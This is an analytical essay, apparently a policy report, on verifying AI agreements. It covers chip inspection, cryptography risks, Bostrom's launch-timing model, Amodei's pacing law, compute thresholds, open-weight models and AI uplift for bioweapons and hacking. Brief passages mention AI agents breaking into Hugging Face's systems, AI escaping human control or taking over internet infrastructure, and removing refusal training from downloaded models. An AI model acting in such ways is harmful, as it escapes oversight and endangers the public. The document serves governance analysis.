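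Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Site inspections, export controls and rough power monitoring are usable now. Counting operations on the chip, proving what a training run did, and building off-switches into chips all need research. One estimate he cites is that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. If chip-makers started at the end of 2026, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

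A faster option is a version of the guarantee processor that engineers could add to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that they could design and test it in less than two years. But philanthropic funds granted only $4.1 million for research on such devices that year, about the price of 137 Nvidia H100 chips.

A few demonstrations have worked on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model while protecting both sides' secrets. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that customers could install to show where its chips are. Machine-learning programs have distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption. But the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the programs on people trying to disguise their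 work.

Laws are less advanced than the technology. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement for large training runs in January 2025. Ansari finds that the European and American rules both relied on figures reported by companies, with no independent technical check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. California's 2025 law on large developers protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

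Governments that wanted a verified slowdown in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, chip counts, cameras, simple meters and whistleblowers, and switch off whatever they could not check. These methods would intrude more on companies, or stop more of their useful work, than the technical methods would.

### If the cryptography fails

Many of the technical methods depend on digital signatures, which show that a chip's certificate, its software or its answer to a location check is genuine. Someone who could forge these signatures could fake a report that a chip training a forbidden model was doing something harmless, or issue unlimited licences for stolen chips.

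In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so rewriting the software would not fix them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the flaws do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency, however, called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

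Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the verification technology is at risk, because the companies are keeping their methods secret. The risk is greatest where designers have built a signature scheme into the chip's circuits. Ansari describes an off-switch design that does this with elliptic-curve signatures, an older kind that post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If the weaknesses extended to that scheme, nobody could repair the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, but replacing the hardware in the world's data centres would take years.

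Governments have not yet built a verification system on the old signatures, so chip designers can still switch to post-quantum ones, though these are longer. One standard post-quantum signature is about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. The off-switch design that Ansari describes would use about 400 million transistors, half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Even if the new signatures required ten times as many, the design would use only 5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

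AI may also find weaknesses in the replacement mathematics, so designers could make a chip require two signatures based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both. Designers can also avoid relying on signatures alone. Ansari thinks that verification equipment should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do, rather than impossible. An inspector can notice a broken seal, or count 9,000 chips in a building that should hold 10,000, without relying on cryptography.

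## The case for building advanced AI first

By the estimates above, governments could not have a full system for checking compliance with AI agreements before the 2030s, and peace or greater economic equality would probably take longer. Some writers conclude that the world should not wait for any of these. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases, reduce poverty and strengthen defences, so they think more people will die with each year of delay.

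### The price of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the harm of delay. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

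His simplest model offers two options. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today lives another 40 years. With it, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and lives another 1,400 years on average. But launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people more years on average if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

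This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. He assumes that people die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year before the launch, and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes sense while the yearly fall in risk is greater than the chance of dying that year. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting a year is well worthwhile when the risk is 50 per cent, because it falls by five percentage points, but not when the risk is 15 per cent, because it falls by only 1.5.

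The waits in this table are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
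| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Even the longest of these waits is much shorter than the 30 years or more that the United States might need to become as equal as Sweden. But in the second row, the model's best policy is to launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everybody, which is about 1.5 billion deaths on average.

### What the model leaves out

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, 40 more years are worth about 18 and 1,400 more years are worth only about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44 per cent. Bostrom discounts this way in his later models, but he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which raises the limit to about 72 per cent.

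The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom leaves the loss of all future generations through extinction for later work. If humanity lasted another thousand years at its present size, about 112 billion lives would be at stake, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1.1 billion of them on average, as many as now die in 18 years. Anyone who gives future people equal weight would wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest, as he himself argued in 2003. A defender can reply that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live centuries from now.

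A higher average can also be unjust. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could mean the share of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would accept killing 96 per cent of people so that the other 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years, but on this reading it would count as an improvement in the simple model, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

Finally, the model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although new treatments would take time to reach billions of people. Weaker AI might also find some of the cures. If it had already stopped ageing, there would be much less reason to hurry. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ageing has already been stopped.

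The model gives one reason to reject equality as a precondition. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching earlier. This holds only if the worst-off receive the treatments, and his paper doesn't address who gets the benefits.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. In one version of his model, they remove the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for the five years after that. A 20 per cent risk would fall to about 10.5 per cent in the first 16 months, but only to about 8 per cent over the next five years. During those five years, nearly 12 per cent of the people alive at the start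 would die of other causes.

Bostrom therefore recommends getting to advanced AI quickly and pausing briefly before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The leading developer could pause by using up some of its lead, without a new enforcement agency. But the pause could last only as long as the lead, and Bostrom puts present leads at a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle.

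These conclusions are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's 2019 paper, which treated 1.2 billion deaths as the devastation of civilisation and considered putting cameras on everybody to prevent it. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, since the 2019 paper is about what a general defence against dangerous inventions would need, while the 2026 paper is about when people alive today would benefit from a particular invention. But in 2019 he suggested building the means of control in advance, and in 2026 he lists "a strong control apparatus" among the ways a pause could go wrong, because it might push the world towards totalitarianism.

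Bostrom also warns that a pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern it. AI would then resemble the glass in his imaginary bomb rather than enriched uranium. Waiting would be more dangerous if weaker AI helped people make bioweapons in the meantime. When he doubles the death rate before launch in the scenario above, the best pause for a 20 per cent risk falls from 16 months to less than seven.

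Someone who believes that the world is vulnerable could therefore see superintelligence as a substitute for worldwide surveillance. It would be a substitute only if it could protect people without watching them, for example by designing vaccines. A superintelligence that looked for plotters would be a more effective form of surveillance.

### A coalition of democracies

Bostrom mostly writes as though humanity could choose one launch date. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead assumes rivalry between countries. It proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, secure the supply of chips and keep them from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer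 than competing.

Peace would follow from the coalition's lead, so it would not have to come first. Amodei also hopes that poor countries could surpass the living standards rich countries have today, though he says he is not confident of this. He sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours peace or democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance, so he thinks it matters who gets advanced AI first.

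He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The history of nuclear sharing is not very reassuring. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, a close ally whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. A country in the lead might refuse to share because the technology can be used for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water.

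AI is easier to share safely than a reactor. The coalition could give away medicines, or provide AI over the internet and cut off anyone who misused it. But countries that relied on this service would have to obey whoever could switch it off. A promise to share would be more convincing if the coalition put the terms into law before it won the race to advanced AI, and gave other countries some control over the data centres.

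The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests, mainly because winning the race is worthless if the winner cannot control the AI. *Current Affairs* objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and to giving the American military more power. The leading countries also might not stay democratic, in which case the durable military advantage Amodei hopes for might make the new regime impossible to remove.

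Amodei replies that somebody will build advanced AI, and that it would be worse if authoritarian governments did. This argument is persuasive when the coalition is racing a close rival, but it does not justify racing at full speed when the coalition is ahead. Amodei has since come to agree that it should slow down.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly. By June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he was calling for outside experts to test the most capable models and for a government agency with the power to block them. In September he concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly.

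Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now finds many useful lessons in current models, and he says that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

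Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law for the companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
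- Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic has already promised.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

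The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build another. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

Amodei's proposed wait is close in length to the first and most productive stage of Bostrom's pause, which lasts about four months. In the scenario described above, a four-month pause is best if the starting risk is about 5 per cent, but a 16-month pause is best if it is 20 per cent. Anyone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should therefore want a much longer wait than Amodei does, although he would let an agency extend it.

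Waiting also reduces the American lead. A company that made two much more capable models a year would spend up to six months waiting, which is about as long as ChinaTalk estimates the lead to be. The lead would shrink by less than that, because the company could continue research using its older models and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Amodei still wants to keep advanced chips from China. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

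Some critics think Amodei hasn't gone nearly far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that the tests and audits would have any real force. He also points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes advanced AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is the most important gap in Amodei's essay, because a 90-day wait helps only if people can recognise a dangerous model when they study it.

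### The employees' letter and regulatory capture

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than Amodei's law. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

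Some signatories have doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Bostrom made the same argument in 2019 for building surveillance early. The argument is easier to accept for pacing, because a misused brake on data centres would harm ordinary people much less than a misused surveillance system.

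Opponents suspect the companies of *regulatory capture*, a form of elite capture in which an industry shapes its own rules to keep competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued in his response to the November essay that regulating companies with armies of lawyers would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave but nothing about doing the same for regulators.

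Anthropic's June proposal exempts small companies by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over 1 billion dollars a year on AI research. But rules can still protect the largest firms from competition with the next largest. If compliance cost 20 million dollars a year, it would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company earning 500 million dollars but only 0.04 per cent of the revenue of one earning 50 billion.

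Amodei's November proposals also contain some terms that a company trying to capture its regulator probably wouldn't want. States could pass stricter laws, companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, and outsiders would work inside their offices. A rule isn't necessarily bad because a company might benefit from it, but that possible benefit is a reason to have somebody else write the details and to make the inspectors independent of the companies.

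### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid both a race for dominance and a powerful regulator. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he calls his approach "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers would speed up technology in general but give priority to inventions that help people protect themselves, such as air filters, vaccines and more secure software. These tools need no central authority that could turn against the public.

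Imperfect defences can add up. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If cleaner indoor air halved the spread, and masks and rapid tests cut the remaining spread by 40 per cent, each person would infect only 0.9 others and the outbreak would die out. Nobody would have to know in advance who would release the virus or which virus it would be.

However, defences tend to arrive late. Scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Buterin proposes installing general defences before an attack. That requires governments and landlords to pay for protection against something that has not happened, and societies adopt such measures slowly, as in Nielsen's example of fire safety.

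Air filters would also do nothing to stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Buterin first suggests making people legally liable for harm that their AI causes. If that were not enough, he would consider cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the bodies could approve only all of the chips or none. So even this advocate of decentralisation would keep a global limit on computing power in reserve, though it would apply to industrial machines and not to personal computers.

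### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. If AI follows this pattern, societies will have time to adapt and will not need drastic measures against a sudden superintelligence.

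They think restricting access to powerful AI is a poor defence, because the knowledge is widespread, training gets cheaper and one leak can undo the effort. Suppose ten companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves. The chance of at least one theft would be 40 per cent within a year and 92 per cent within five. Preventing this would take very strict controls on everyone able to build such a model. Those controls would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so a failure at any of them could affect everybody.

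Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They would put most defences against misuse where attacks occur. A model often cannot distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They also favour open competition, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

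Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast already looks too slow for the AI industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that software firms adopt software unusually quickly, and that hospitals and factories do not. But slow adoption makes defence harder, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to approve the tools that would protect it.

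Resilience is a good policy for fraud, most cyberattacks and other harms that a society can survive and learn from. It offers much less protection against a pathogen that kills billions of people or a government that nobody can remove, since there may be no chance to recover. Restricting access to a few models can be worthwhile for those dangers even if it only delays the models' spread, because defenders could use the extra months to prepare.

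## How few people and how little compute could cause a catastrophe

How long a restriction can delay a catastrophe depends mostly on how much computing power (compute) it takes to make and run a dangerous model. If that takes a giant data centre, governments can inspect machines without monitoring people. If a small group can do it with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to look everywhere, and Bostrom's argument for monitoring people applies again.

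A small group could get dangerous AI by training a model, downloading one that someone else trained, or paying to use a company's model over the internet. Training takes by far the most compute. A customer of an AI company needs only a laptop, but the company can see what the customer asks for and close the account.

### The chips for one training run

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. One chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 32,000 chips. They would cost nearly a billion dollars and draw about 32 megawatts, enough for satellites to spot the site.

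But the number falls every year because of *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that these methods divide the compute needed by about six each year. It put the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. The table applies this rate to the example.

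| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Price at $30,000 a chip | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $965 million | 32 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $161 million | 5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | $27 million | 0.9 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $4.5 million | 0.15 megawatts |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 | $0.7 million | 0.025 megawatts |

After about eight months the site would draw less than 10 megawatts, and the program that Clymer tested on satellite images found no sites that small. After two years a rich cult could afford the chips. A group willing to run the chips for a year instead of 90 days would need only a quarter as many. The table also doesn't include speed gains from newer chips.

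### What this does to a fixed limit

A *compute threshold* is a number of operations above which a rule applies. The European Union places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law uses 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Anybody could then develop it without crossing the European threshold. A company that stays just under a fixed limit can also build a better model every year.

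Each tenfold cut in the limit keeps it effective for only another 15 months. If an ability takes 10²⁷ operations today and governments want a limit that will still cover it in ten years, they would have to set the limit at about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 performs in half a day. That limit would apply to a great many universities and small businesses. If methods improved only threefold a year, the limit could be about a thousand times higher, but ten chips would still reach it in seven weeks.

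Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger at any one time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern, while some trained with much less could pose significant risks.

Few advocates of compute thresholds defend a fixed number. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and including a way to update it. In its June 2026 proposal for a law, Anthropic (2026) accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense. That would be a better rule, but it is harder to enforce from outside, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they are for but can't test a model without knowing that it exists.

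The verification methods of Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately exclude smaller ones. The methods would cover the run in the table in the first year, but no longer by the second. Baker and colleagues also warn that confirming a model stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit was the right one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it learns to do particular jobs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replies that this measure does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says he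 compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general ability, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

This matters for small groups as well as companies. Anyone who downloads a good model gets the first stage of training for free and could add dangerous skills with a much smaller training run.

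### How far to trust the sixfold rate

Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So the first row of the table is close to the present frontier.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Such an agreement might let companies publish better methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods helps people whom nobody is watching.

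Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had said *most* models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would need about 480,000 chips on the table's assumptions. The most dangerous abilities may first appear in runs of that size, which would be very hard to hide. However, if the number of chips needed falls sixfold a year, a run 15 times larger could be done on any given number of chips only 18 months after the smaller run could.

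The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The speedup could come from more compute as well as better methods, so it does not mean the sixfold rate has doubled. METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so a small group still needs some of the few people who know how to train a frontier model.

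The group also may not be able to use the companies' best methods. Anthropic removed the details of what was driving its speed from the published report, partly because they might help others go faster. Such secrets leak, but not immediately.

The best reason to doubt the lower rows of the table is that some methods work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times. The sixfold rate may therefore overstate how fast small runs improve. If efficiency rose sixfold in the first year, then fourfold, threefold and twofold as the run shrank, the run would need about 220 chips after four years instead of 25. A group would find it much harder to buy 220 chips unnoticed, but they would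 be no easier to spot by satellite.

### Downloading a model instead

A group that wants a dangerous model would usually find it easier to wait for one to appear online than to train one. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take the files back, and a user with some skill can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models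 are probably further behind the best AI in existence.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for misuse than general ability does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI have both measured this gap, and Epoch AI lists its results in *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured it | What they measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
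| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The two cyber estimates use different tests and different models, so they do not show whether the gap has widened since the summer. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber ability of any open model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

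Even the longest current estimate is well under a year. By contrast, a small group would have to wait two or three years to afford training a frontier model, even at a sixfold rate. So for the next few years, the danger from small groups depends more on what large companies publish than on what those groups could train.

On balance, this strengthens the case for checking machines. Few companies can train these models, and they use large data centres, so a rule requiring them to test a model before publishing its files would affect almost nobody else. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

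Holding back closed models may also delay open ones, since many of the best open models come from Chinese laboratories that follow American releases. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories waited longer to release a model, the gap between their releases and the Chinese ones would probably stay the same or even widen. But a single laboratory could undo the delay by publishing a dangerous model.

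### Running the model takes chips too

A model's files are not much use without the hardware to run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier*, the files of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, take up about 1.56 terabytes. A good gaming graphics card has about 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill the memory of 65 cards. In practice, users need at least eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more.

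A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared open models by the hardware they need. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla says most people who have the largest open models can't run them.

But renting eight chips is easy. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would be much less intrusive than watching everybody. The protection also fades over time, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best AI from at most a year earlier.

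Having few chips still limits what a group can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they are given more compute. A company that trained a model on 32,000 chips could afterwards run it on 4,000 servers of eight chips each, while a group with one server would have 1/4,000 of that capacity. A plan that needs a very large number of AI agents, such as taking over a large part of the internet, would therefore be much harder for the group than for the company.

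This is less reassuring for an attack with a pathogen, because the plotter might need good answers to only a few hundred questions, and one server could provide them in a day.

### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers give AI to some novices and not others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the most realistic one in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 novices to attempt supervised laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly chose which novices could use the leading AI models of the time and which had only the internet.

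AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI, though that difference could have arisen by chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

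The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. If AI had truly doubled the share of people who finished, from about 7 to 13 per cent, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it.

AI helped much more with written work. Zhang and colleagues, also reporting in February 2026, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also tried four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

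Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked, but not the practical skill. Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a beginner may not notice or be able to describe. A real attack would also involve difficult steps that the laboratory trial left out, such as obtaining dangerous material.

Neither trial is a good guide to the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. The trials also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more than novices from an AI that could help with design.

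The effect of AI help with laboratory work depends on how many attackers the other obstacles would stop. As an invented example, suppose that 8,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could, that 1 per cent of them seriously try, and that 5 per cent of those who try can do the laboratory work. Four people would then get through the laboratory stage. If the remaining steps stopped 99 in every 100, the expected number of successful attackers would be 0.04, and an AI that doubled success in the laboratory would raise it to 0.08. If the remaining steps stopped only half, the same AI would raise it from two to four, though two would already be too many if the pathogen could kill billions.

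### Hacking

The evidence that AI helps unskilled people is stronger in hacking. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers looked for devices with weak passwords, so they did not need to find new flaws, and they moved on when a target had better protection.

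Open models can now do harder work. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers are experts, so this does not show what a novice could do, but a novice could easily afford the price.

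More powerful tools are probably coming. In April 2026, AISI observed two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model starting sometime between August and November.

The evidence on hacking is strong, but it matters least to Bostrom's argument. Stolen data and broken hospital systems do great harm, and people die when hospitals stop working, but it is hard to see how one small group of hackers could kill 1.2 billion people. A biological attack might kill that many, but the evidence that AI helps novices in biology is still weak.

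Defenders also benefit from these tools. The software company Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Another expert, Papadatos, told The Next Web that Delangue was overstating this, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

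The gap between closed and open models gives defenders a head start, because they can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. With a six-month gap, an organisation that repairs its systems within a month is well protected, while one that takes nine months is exposed for three months. So the gap protects well-run technology companies much better than hospitals and water utilities.

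### What would settle it

A larger version of the laboratory trial would help most. To have a good chance of detecting whether AI doubled the share of people who finish, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, which would make the trial about four times the size of Hong and Kleinman's. They should use current models, including open ones that fit on a few chips, and add a group of trained biologists. Repeating the trial every year would show whether the practical obstacles still hindered people as the models improved.

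Somebody should also test the table of chip numbers directly. A government institute could choose a closed model that has shown a dangerous ability and ask a skilled team to match it using 500 chips, one year and only published methods. The team would have about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the number used in the run in the first row. It would have to work in a secure building and destroy the result.

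If the team failed by a wide margin and AI still made little difference in the laboratory, inspecting large data centres and testing models before release would be enough for now. If the team succeeded but the laboratory trial found no effect, it would be better to put the checks on the physical steps, for example by screening every DNA order. Bostrom's case for surveillance would be hard to rebut only if a few people with a few hundred chips could make such a model, novices could use it to finish the laboratory work, and checks on materials failed to stop them.

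## How much watching the proposed AI agreements would need

Governments could keep dangerous models away from small groups by agreeing to limit how far anybody develops AI. Opponents often say that enforcing such limits would require a global surveillance state, and supporters answer that nobody is proposing one.

Some opponents think the limits would lead to global surveillance even if nobody intended it. If developers learn to train large models over the internet, rules for data centres will stop working, and these critics expect governments to respond with more intrusive rules. They also doubt that officials would choose the most private design. Shavit presented his scheme for checking chips as a set of open problems, so a government in a hurry might use something cruder. And if AI comes to do most of the world's important thinking, a government that decides which models may exist will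 have power over almost everything.

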